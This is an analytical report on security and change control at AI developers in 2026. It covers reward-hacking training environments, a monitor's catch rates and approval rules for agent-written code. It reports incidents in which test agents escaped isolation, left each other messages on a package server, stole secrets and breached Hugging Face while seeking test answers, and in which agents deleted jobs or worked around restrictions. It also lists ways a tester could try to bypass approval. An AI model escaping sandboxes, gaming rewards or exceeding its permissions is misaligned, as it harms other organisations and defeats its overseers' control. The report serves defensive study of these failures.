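In the spring of 2026, Anthropic applied strict change control to part of its reinforcement learning research, which customers never see. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Each task has an environment, which includes the tools the model may use and the program that scores its work. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to cheat, and the released version may keep that habit.

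Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to review each case, and faults began to appear faster than they could be fixed. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and, while investigating, found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

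In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. Its quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). Every repaired environment had to pass the new review and receive a new certification before it could enter another training run.

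A freeze on new environments alone would only have reduced the backlog temporarily. Suppose a company creates 100 environments a week and can vet 80, so the backlog grows by 20 a week. A four-week freeze lets reviewers clear 320, but at the old rates the same backlog would return within 16 weeks. Anthropic's rebuilt review and its new specification, which every environment now has to meet, therefore mattered more than the pause. Anthropic hasn't published how many environments it now creates and vets, so outsiders can't tell whether review is keeping up.

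Some flawed environments also stayed in training because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated flags as false alarms. Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to expect them, and an owner waiting for a training run has a reason to agree that a flag is false. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A company with this problem could require a written reason for each dismissal and have someone from another team recheck a random sample.

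Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating, to find out what such environments can do. In simulated security tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment is a good reason to treat environments as carefully as production code. But because it used a high concentration of flawed environments, it can't show how much harm the flagged 10 percent would have done when mixed with sound ones.

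Anthropic also had to undo some training. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was earning rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company returned to a copy of the model saved before the behavior appeared, changed the environments and resumed training from there. The rollback set training back three days. It was possible only because Anthropic had kept the earlier copy and noticed the problem soon enough.

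### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes its own infrastructure in unusual detail.

The research jobs had no direct internet access. They installed software from an internal package server, and many of them shared a credential for it by design. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet, and they also used the server to leave each other messages. A shared credential makes such activity harder to trace to one job, and responders can't revoke it without interrupting all the other jobs that use it.

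OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. Around 26 May, more than six weeks earlier, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw how the agents were using the package server, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

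The agents' heavy use brought the package server down late on 4 July, and responders then found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI says rebuilding the server erased the message board as a side effect. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

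The team had fixed a flaw in the software and treated the incident as closed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognize how significant the agents' messages were. Before the restart, someone should have had to show that the isolation would hold even if the package server had another unknown flaw. Anthropic's recertification rule required similar proof from the owners of training environments.

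Standing privileges made the damage inside OpenAI worse. On 19 July, agents that had taken over part of the research environment used credentials they found there to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet. Reviewing infrastructure files does little to protect the network if a program holds credentials that let it change the network directly. OpenAI traced that day's alerts to the tests, and on 20 July it connected them with the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

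### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced most of its repairs on 18 August and described them more fully in the technical report later that month.

| Weakness | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Jobs could reach vulnerable shared services | Remove, replace or isolate those services |
| Accounts held broad permissions all the time | Reduce standing privileges |
| Internal services offered an indirect way to the internet | Approve only a short list of destinations, with two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk jobs |
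| Compromised programs could open new network paths | Prevent jobs and services from changing their own network boundaries |
| Staff let a suspicious test continue | Pause the activity unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false |

The 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring, which examines the models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment already knowing what the agents had done. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they let the test run despite having an alert.

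The report calls its security measures "changes made", but it describes many as still in progress. For example, OpenAI "is developing" a tool to stop tests across the whole company. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings about the incident, and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behavior. None of this shows that the new controls work; an outside team would have to attack the rebuilt environment to establish that.

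OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. This is modest evidence for separating research from production, although the separation did not protect Hugging Face.

### No altered software shipped from Hugging Face

OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents used a stolen key to modify a private source repository at Hugging Face and open a draft pull request, which also started one of the repository's automated jobs. The pull request was never merged, and nothing from it reached a release or production.

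In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face says it verified that its container images and published packages were clean, and found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, states the finding more broadly, saying that no unauthorized commit, workflow change, container image or package shipped. He rightly warns that this doesn't mean the intruders lacked write access.

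Hugging Face's review process may have stopped the agents, but they were looking for test answers, and a draft is not a serious attempt to get a change into production. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor would have tried harder. The draft also started an automated job before anyone had approved it, so such jobs need isolation even in a repository where every merge requires review.

Hugging Face didn't explain how it had verified its software. If every image had signed provenance, checking it would be much easier than searching each program for signs of tampering. Hugging Face said it had since introduced stricter admission controls, the rules about what its clusters may start.

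### The cost in delayed research

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the incident, it paused all model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access in its research clusters. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. So were many jobs involving its next model, Astra, that hadn't yet moved to the new environments. Safety and alignment research was to move first.

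OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that this was not a pause on all research, training or customer products. Not all of the delay came from the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company told reporters the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

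OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors, though it says the figure varies a lot between workloads. At 20 percent, if a company has 10,000 chips for such work and can't buy more, about 8,300 can run the models and the other 1,700 are needed for monitoring, so research loses about a sixth of its capacity.

Besides reassigning engineers, Anthropic temporarily moved researchers from training work to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. After the incidents it reported in July, the company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

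Earlier investment would have been less disruptive for both companies, because they had to rebuild systems that researchers were using. Neither has estimated what the delays cost, so it's impossible to say whether it would also have been cheaper. A company setting up a new cluster can block outbound traffic and give each job its own credential before the first experiment runs. If it waits, it will first have to find out which experiments depend on the open connections and the shared password, and some of those experiments will stop working when it removes that access.

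## When AI agents write, review and run changes

The models that write code for experiments also write much of the software that AI developers run in production. A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands until it has finished a task. An engineer can describe a change to a coding agent, which then opens the pull request. A second agent may review the change, and a third may release it.

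Two-person review works partly because writing a change usually takes much longer than reading it, so one reviewer can keep up with several authors. But a coding agent can write in ten minutes what takes a person an hour to read carefully. Agents also often run with all the permissions of whoever started them, including ones the task doesn't need. If the log shows two accounts behind a change, one person may have controlled both.

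### How much code AI writes

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Google said in April that AI generated 75 percent of its new code. Both companies produced these figures themselves and defined them differently. Anthropic counts merged code, while Google's "new code" might include code that was never merged. Neither percentage shows how many of the changes a person read. Anthropic's August risk report is less specific, crediting Claude with a "large majority" of merged production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

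OpenAI's share is also at least 75 percent, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Its analysis of open-source AI projects from 224 organizations suggests a trend beyond one researcher. The projects produced more code, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and changes from automated accounts received far fewer comments still.

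Other studies of open-source projects give conflicting evidence about how closely people read AI-written changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review, even though 67.5 percent came from contributors who didn't own the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but that those from four of the five agents it studied received more comments. The two studies classify pull requests differently, which may explain some of the conflict. The number of comments is also a poor measure of how closely someone read a change, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add.

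### Twice as many pull requests at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, and about 90 percent carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

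The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and kept rising with use. Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may see smaller gains.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the pull requests. They reviewed 68 percent of them, down from 89 percent, while automated tools reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without a comment.

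The percentages understate the increase in pull requests without human review because the total number also grew. Out of every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. Later there were 209 for every 100 before, and if the later percentage applies to them, 67 had no human review, six times as many. The added pull requests were also larger, so reviewers had more to read in each one.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged and the share they later reverted both stayed flat. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. The flat rates are weak evidence that review was as careful as before, for reasons that He and colleagues explain.

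The revert rate can stay the same while review gets worse, because it depends on how many flaws authors introduce as well as how many reviewers miss. Suppose people write seriously flawed changes 10 percent of the time and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, so 2 percent of all changes reach production with a serious flaw. If AI tools write seriously flawed changes only 4 percent of the time but reviewers catch just half of them, the result is again 2 percent. But if reviewers catch deliberate flaws at the same rates as accidental ones, an insider's chance of getting one past review has risen from 20 to 50 percent.

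Engineers also revert a change only if they notice a problem with it. They may not notice a slow memory leak for weeks, or a backdoor at all. If the revert rate stays flat while the number of changes doubles, there will be about twice as many reverts, each of which may have affected customers.

More changes also make staged rollout harder to manage. If a service releases five changes a week and each takes a week to reach every region, about five are in progress at any time, and ten pairs of changes could interfere. With ten changes a week, there are 45 pairs. When something breaks, engineers will have more trouble telling which change caused it. A team can bundle several changes into one release, but then rolling back a faulty change removes the others too.

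### Automated review at Anthropic

By May 2025, Claude was helping with routine re-reviews at Anthropic. Anthropic's pilot risk report, which covers the summer of 2025, has a section on monitoring pull requests. By February 2026, Anthropic had a Claude model checking proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. Checking for mismatches is particularly useful against sabotage, because someone hiding a backdoor normally has to claim that the change does something else.

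The model mostly reviews infrastructure code, since researchers don't always merge their code into the main repository. Anthropic also runs automatic tests of security rules. For example, if two machines must never exchange traffic, a test checks that they can't. Such a test can catch a mistake that every reviewer missed, because it checks the system's behavior rather than its code.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, says that people also review code before it enters the shared codebases. These contain some of the research code and the large majority of nontrivial code used directly for infrastructure or model development. At the end of August, Anthropic said its safeguards for internal agents include automated review of infrastructure changes before they are merged. It did not say whether the automated reviewer can block a merge, or whether a person must still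 approve every change.

Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews check agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. His description makes the second question more pressing. It is hard to reconcile with the April account unless he meant less sensitive code, or people now approve changes without reading them.

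Neither the February nor the April report gives a detection rate for the pull-request reviewer. The February report does give rates for another monitor, which watches coding agents while they work:

| Test | Number of attacks | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in artificial sessions | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks from outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
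| Real sessions edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

The last test is the most realistic but includes only five attacks. A monitor that misses 45 percent of attacks would catch all five about one time in 20. In the first two tests, Anthropic and the institute used older Claude models to generate some of the material, so the results may not hold for attacks by newer models.

The rates also cover only the monitor, which is the first step. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week, a second model removed likely false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic hadn't tested the second model in the same way, so the 91 percent isn't the chance that a person would learn of an attack. By August, about 50 cases a week went to people for review, according to ai.rud.is.

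### Whether an AI reviewer can replace a second person

The best argument for an AI reviewer is that it can read every line of every change, at any hour. Human reviewers often don't, as the rise in approvals without comment suggests. In the review experiments described earlier, people found far more security flaws when told to look for them. A company can give an AI reviewer that instruction every time without repetition weakening its effect. The company can also run several AI reviews of the same change, each looking for a different kind of problem.

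The main argument against using AI to review AI-written changes is that the reviewer may share the author's mistakes. If a model misunderstands how a library works, it may write faulty code and also approve the same fault in code it reviews. Suppose an AI author introduces 100 flaws, of which 20 come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares. The reviewer misses all 20, plus eight of the other 80, for a total of 28. A second review by the same model might catch most of those eight, but about 21 flaws would remain. A person who catches only half of what the first review missed would leave 14. In this invented example, the person is more useful as a second check, even though the model is the better reviewer overall.

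At Anthropic, the reviewing model was also a generation behind the model that wrote much of the code. In February, employees mainly used Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.5 reviewed the pull requests. In April, employees used the newer Mythos Preview heavily for coding, while Opus 4.6 reviewed the pull requests. Anthropic described the gap in ability between those two models as larger than the gaps between earlier releases. An older reviewer helps because it may not share all of the newer model's habits, but it may also fail to understand the newer model's code.

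A company can reduce the overlap by using a reviewer model from another developer, although it may not want to show its code to a competitor. It can also give the reviewer the original request and the finished code but not the author's explanation, because a plausible explanation can mislead a model as easily as a person.

Having an AI review every change is therefore useful, but a company shouldn't count the AI as the second person for sensitive changes. But human approval adds little if the person doesn't understand the code. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were then worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

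Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" to address this. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but they don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since hardly anyone can. If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it must wait until they fix the problem. Repeated failures can lead to a rollback.

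Sampling limits the work involved, and people may read more carefully if they know an auditor could question them. But the proposal is new, and the researchers give no results from trying it at an AI developer. A team could also prepare for the meeting by studying code it had approved weeks earlier without understanding it. The audit would then improve the team's understanding but conceal the failure of the original review.

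### Agents with their operators' permissions

An agent with access to production can make changes directly as well as propose them, and a direct change may have no pull request for anyone to review.

The agent described earlier, which deleted other jobs on a cluster at Anthropic, also acted directly. ai.rud.is reports that AI use by the employee who set the task wasn't being logged, and that Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from running with their permission checks switched off. Monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

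With better monitoring, Anthropic would have learned sooner what had happened, but the jobs might still have been lost. If the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, as Anthropic believes, a simpler rule that agents can delete only what they created would have been enough to save the others. The cluster could have enforced this rule if each agent had its own identity and the cluster recorded which one started each job.

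### The disputed outage at Amazon Web Services

An outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 raises a similar problem, although Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause. The newspaper reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system used by customers. According to The Decoder's summary, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (Hart, 2026) adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes, but in this case had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

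Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud service "entirely false".

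The two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage are compatible on what matters most for access control, which is that somebody had given a role too much power and an agent with that role could do something drastic. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a system that customers were using, so calling the tool's involvement a coincidence is too generous.

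Amazon's fix included mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that some access didn't need it before. Its pipeline had long blocked unreviewed code, but an agent that acts directly on production can bypass the pipeline.

### Amazon's website outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from seeing prices or paying. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages.

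Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

A separate identity for the agent wouldn't have prevented this, because a person carried out the advice. The job deletions at Anthropic also began with outdated text, in that case instructions that an agent followed. Once agents read a company's wiki pages and instruction files before acting, these documents affect production much as configuration does. Those that describe operations on important systems need an owner and a review deadline.

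Accounts also differ on whether Amazon introduced a new approval rule. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the website's technology, wanted senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, under which engineers must get two reviews and document each change before deploying it.

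These statements could all be accurate if Treadwell's first idea was replaced by a rule covering every change to the 335 systems, with or without AI. That rule would also work better. Engineers have a reason not to disclose AI use if doing so means another approval, and at a company where AI writes most of the code, a rule for AI-assisted changes would cover nearly every change anyway. A rule based on the system affected is harder to avoid because the server can detect which system a change touches.

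### Separate identities for agents

An agent should have its own account, linked in the log to the person who started it. An investigator can then tell whether the person or the agent made a change, and the security team can shut down the agent without locking the person out. The agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and none that the person lacks. Those permissions should expire when the task ends, and any agents it starts should receive the same permissions or fewer.

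Companies should never give AI agents certain permissions. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls, which keeps it from simply granting itself more access. Anthropic also reports that its models have occasionally worked around restrictions to finish a task, so a company has to enforce these limits in its permission system and not only in the agent's instructions.

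A drawback of narrow permissions is that an agent that keeps running into them will keep asking a person for help. In February, Anthropic wrote that employees' approval of the commands its coding agents propose was a weak safeguard, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless and people stopped being careful. Most users had set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. A company can let agents do routine work in an isolated environment without asking, and require approval only for the few actions that could cause real damage.

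### Counting people instead of accounts

Once agents have their own accounts, a server that merely requires two different accounts can mistake one person for two. If an engineer's agent opens a pull request and the engineer approves it, the log shows an author and a separate reviewer. For the purpose of approval, the server should treat a person and all the agents that person runs as one party:

| Author | Approver | People who have agreed to the change |
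|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | Ana | One |
| Ana | Ana's agent | One |
| Ana's agent | Ben, after reading the change | Two |
| Ana's agent | Ben's agent, running unattended | One |
| An agent that runs on a schedule | Ben | One |

The fourth case is the hardest to detect because two employees appear in the log. Ben's agent should submit its review under its own account, and the server should record that review without counting it as Ben's approval. In the last case, nobody asked for the change, so a sensitive change needs approval from another person as well as Ben. SLSA's highest source level lets companies allow "trusted robots" to merge dependency updates, but companies shouldn't extend that exception to coding agents, which can write almost anything.

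### Matching human review to the risk

Requiring people to review more code in the same time leaves them less time for each change. Suppose 100 engineers each spend 40 minutes a day reviewing, and their agents produce 1,000 changes a day. If people have to review every change, they can spend an average of four minutes on each. If they review only the riskiest 150, they can spend almost 27 minutes on each, or about 13 minutes per reviewer if two people have to approve it.

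| Kind of change | Suggested approval |
|---|---|
| Tests, documents and tools that can't reach production | AI review and automatic tests; people read a random sample |
| Ordinary production services | AI review, automatic tests and one owner of the code, who must not be the agent's operator |
| Access to model weights, signing keys, safety classifiers, access rules, or the AI reviewer's own instructions | AI review, automatic tests and two people besides the operator, one of them from outside the team |

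The middle group may still be too large for careful review. The company then has to slow its agents down, hire or free up more reviewers, or accept less careful review of some services and say so openly. Otherwise, reviewers under pressure will decide for themselves which changes to approve without reading.

The server should classify a change by the files and permissions involved, not by the author's description, because an agent may mistakenly describe a dangerous change as routine. The server can also reject pull requests above a certain size. This forces the agent to split its work into pieces a person can read, although a reviewer also needs to see how the pieces fit together.

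### Limits on deletion

Deletion needs its own limits because an agent can delete a great deal before anyone reacts. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for irreversible actions. A program such as Google's "safe proxy" can enforce the limits on both people and agents.

By default, an agent should be able to delete only things it created. For anything else, it would submit a list of items to delete, and a person would approve that exact list. The storage system can then hide the files for a week before erasing them, so an engineer who notices a mistake can restore them. But stopping a running job immediately destroys its unsaved work, so a cluster should save the job's progress first where it can.

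The proxy can also limit deletions, for example to 20 an hour, and pause the agent when it reaches the limit. Backups should be in an account that neither the agent nor its operator can delete from. On a test system, deleting and recreating the environment may be a good repair, so the agent can keep that ability there. In production, the agent should have to create the replacement, show that it works and move customers over before a person approves deleting the old environment.

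## How to judge whether the controls hold

A company can have a written rule for every control described so far and still run unreviewed software, so someone has to check whether the rules work in practice. The assessor may be an outside auditor, a large customer, a regulator or the company's own security team, and all of them need much the same evidence.

| Step | Records to request | Worrying sign |
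|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope and the attacker | Systems that hold or read model weights; accounts that can change them; the written threat model; contracts with cloud partners | Nobody knows who controls the host system |
| Measure coverage | A full inventory of services and machines, showing where each control blocks, only reports, or is absent | A percentage with no list behind it |
| Trace real changes | Pull requests, approvals, provenance, deployment decisions, rollout logs | A running program with no matching approval |
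| Attempt a prohibited change | Written permission, the test plan, alert logs, response times | The attempt works, or nobody notices it |
| Count overrides and exceptions | Every emergency use, exemption and change to a protection setting in the past year | Exceptions with no owner or end date |

### Scope and attacker

A control can only be judged against a particular attacker. Two-person review may stop a thief who has one engineer's password but not two engineers working together. The assessor should therefore start with a question narrow enough to answer, such as "Without a second person's agreement, can one employee, or someone using that employee's account, change any software that reads the weights of our released models?"

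The assessment should cover everywhere the weights go, including research clusters and cloud partners. For example, Anthropic requires its partners to have audit logs and protections against insiders, so an assessor should ask what evidence Anthropic collects from them.

An assessor can also compare a developer's old plans with later descriptions of its controls. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require code review for production code and provenance for packages. The review rules it described in May 2025 are narrower and focus on its most sensitive repositories. The plan was explicitly non-binding, and the broader review rule may exist without appearing in the later document, so an assessor should ask whether it ever took effect.

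### The share of production covered

Suppose a deployment check is meant to block unapproved software on 90 percent of machines, and testing shows that at most 1 percent of those machines run it anyway. Up to 10.9 percent of the fleet could then be running unapproved software (the 10 percent with no check, plus 1 percent of the other 90). More testing of the covered machines can't bring this upper limit below 10 percent. The assessor also needs to know which machines lack the check, because even a small unchecked group may include the ones that serve the best model.

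The claim "We monitor our internal agents" can be true whether monitors read a large share of the agents' activity or very little of it, so readers need coverage figures to judge it. ai.rud.is lists the rates at which Anthropic's automated monitors sample internal AI use. One monitor reads 25 percent of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If the monitor picks requests at random, it has an 18 percent chance of reading at least one of 100 requests that an agent makes in the second group (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

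### Following a change to the machine

For the rewritten token picker, an assessor would first open the pull request and check who approved the final version. The provenance should name that revision, and its hash should match the one in the deployment decision. The rollout log should show the first machine, the waits and any alarms. Finally, the assessor would query a live server for the hash of the program it's running. Ideally, the assessor should watch an employee fetch these records from the original systems, since a company can choose which screenshots to send.

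A sample of pull requests cannot include a change that had no pull request, so the assessor should also pick running programs at random and trace each one back to an approval. This second sample could reveal a program that an engineer installed by hand.

Auditors often check around 25 instances of a control that operates many times a day. If a fraction *p* of all changes break the rules, the chance that 25 randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − *p*)²⁵. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 11 percent. So a clean sample of 25 can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that the company breaks its own rules in about one change out of nine.

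| Changes traced, with no violation | Highest violation rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the assessor finds no violations, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of changes checked. One violation among the 25 raises the limit to about 18 percent, so the result depends heavily on whether the company may explain a violation away and substitute another change.

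Even a large sample may provide little evidence about the most sensitive systems. If only 2 percent of changes touch the code that reads the weights, a random sample of 299 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are clean, the violation rate in that group could still be 39 percent. The assessor should sample these changes separately, or check every one if there are few enough.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find sabotage. If a company makes 20,000 changes a year and one is malicious, a sample of 299 has a 1.5 percent chance of including it. Even if the sample includes it, the records for that change might look perfect, because the attacker may have stolen an approver's account.

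If the records are in good order, a computer can check every running program instead of a sample. It can compare each program's hash with the provenance records and check that each record leads to an approved revision. This avoids sampling error but depends on the records being correct, so the assessor should still trace some changes by hand.

### Trying to break the rules

Records show how a control treated people who mostly followed the rules. To learn how it treats someone who doesn't, a tester has to try a prohibited change. With the company's permission, the tester could:

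- approve a pull request from a second account that the tester also controls
- add a line to a pull request after a colleague has approved it
- start a harmless program that the official build system didn't produce, under the service identity that can read the weights
- change a classifier's settings by hand
- request access to the weights and try to approve the request

The tester should make a change that has no effect, such as adding a comment to a file. One or two senior people should know about the test and be able to stop it, but the on-call staff shouldn't know, because the tester is also measuring their response. Decoys make the riskiest tests safer. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights meant to attract intruders. By copying a decoy, a tester can check whether the bandwidth limit and alarms work without accessing the real weights.

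A successful attempt proves there's a gap, but a failed one shows only that that particular tester couldn't get through by that route on that day. The company should repeat the tests after major changes and let testers choose some routes that its own staff didn't suggest.

Anthropic has let an outsider attack its system for monitoring internal AI use. According to ai.rud.is, an employee of METR, the AI safety organization, spent three weeks on this in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A published failure like this is good evidence that the tester was really trying. But the test isn't evidence about code review or access to weights, which are separate controls.

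### Counting overrides and exceptions

The assessor should build the list of exceptions from system logs and compare it with the company's register. A deployment that skipped the check but doesn't appear in the register is a finding in itself, and so is the removal of protection from a protected branch, even for ten minutes.

How long exceptions last matters as much as how many there are. Anthropic's safeguard gap on its feedback platforms would have counted as one exception, but it lasted eleven months, longer than ten 30-day exceptions combined. In May 2025, Anthropic said it wanted better metrics to make sure staff resolved exceptions on time. An assessor could now ask to see those metrics.

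For each past failure, the assessor should also ask how long it lasted and who found it. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of US Representative Casar (2026) addresses the three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic says the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, which is a fair reading of the dates.

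### What common certificates test

Many customers cannot trace a change or attempt a forbidden one, so they have to rely on a certificate or an auditor's report. These are useful, but customers can learn little about change control from their names alone.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Under CC8.1, the criterion for change management, a company should authorize, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures before putting them into effect.

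The company chooses its own controls to meet that criterion. One company might use a server that rejects unreviewed code, another might have a manager sign a ticket, and both could pass. The full report describes the auditor's tests and lists any exceptions found, but companies usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement. A customer should ask for the full report, then check whether it covers research clusters and whether it leaves out the cloud provider.

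ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that holds the certificate has shown an auditor that it identifies risks, chooses controls and reviews them regularly. The 2022 edition's list of controls includes change management, privileged access and access to source code. A company may leave a control out if it justifies the omission in its Statement of Applicability, so an assessor should request that document and the certificate's exact scope.

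NIST Special Publication 800-53 catalogs security controls for US federal systems, and many private companies also use it. Under control CM-3, an organization decides which changes it will control, reviews each one for its effect on security, and keeps records. Under CM-5, it restricts who can make changes. Neither basic control requires a second person to take part in each change. That requirement is in CM-5(4), an optional addition that NIST leaves out of even its standard set for high-impact systems. A company can therefore follow the standard set in full and still let one administrator change production alone.

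Anthropic says its program incorporates standards from this catalog and reports SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 among its attestations. Anthropic therefore probably has an orderly change process, and auditors have probably looked at part of it. This doesn't show whether approvers read what they approve, or whether an auditor ever tried to bypass approval. The SLSA levels are more specific but cover only source code and builds.

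### RAND's five security levels

None of these standards specifies how strong an attacker the controls should withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, proposes a scale of five security levels. A developer at each level should probably be able to stop a corresponding type of attacker from stealing the weights.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one attack |
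|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

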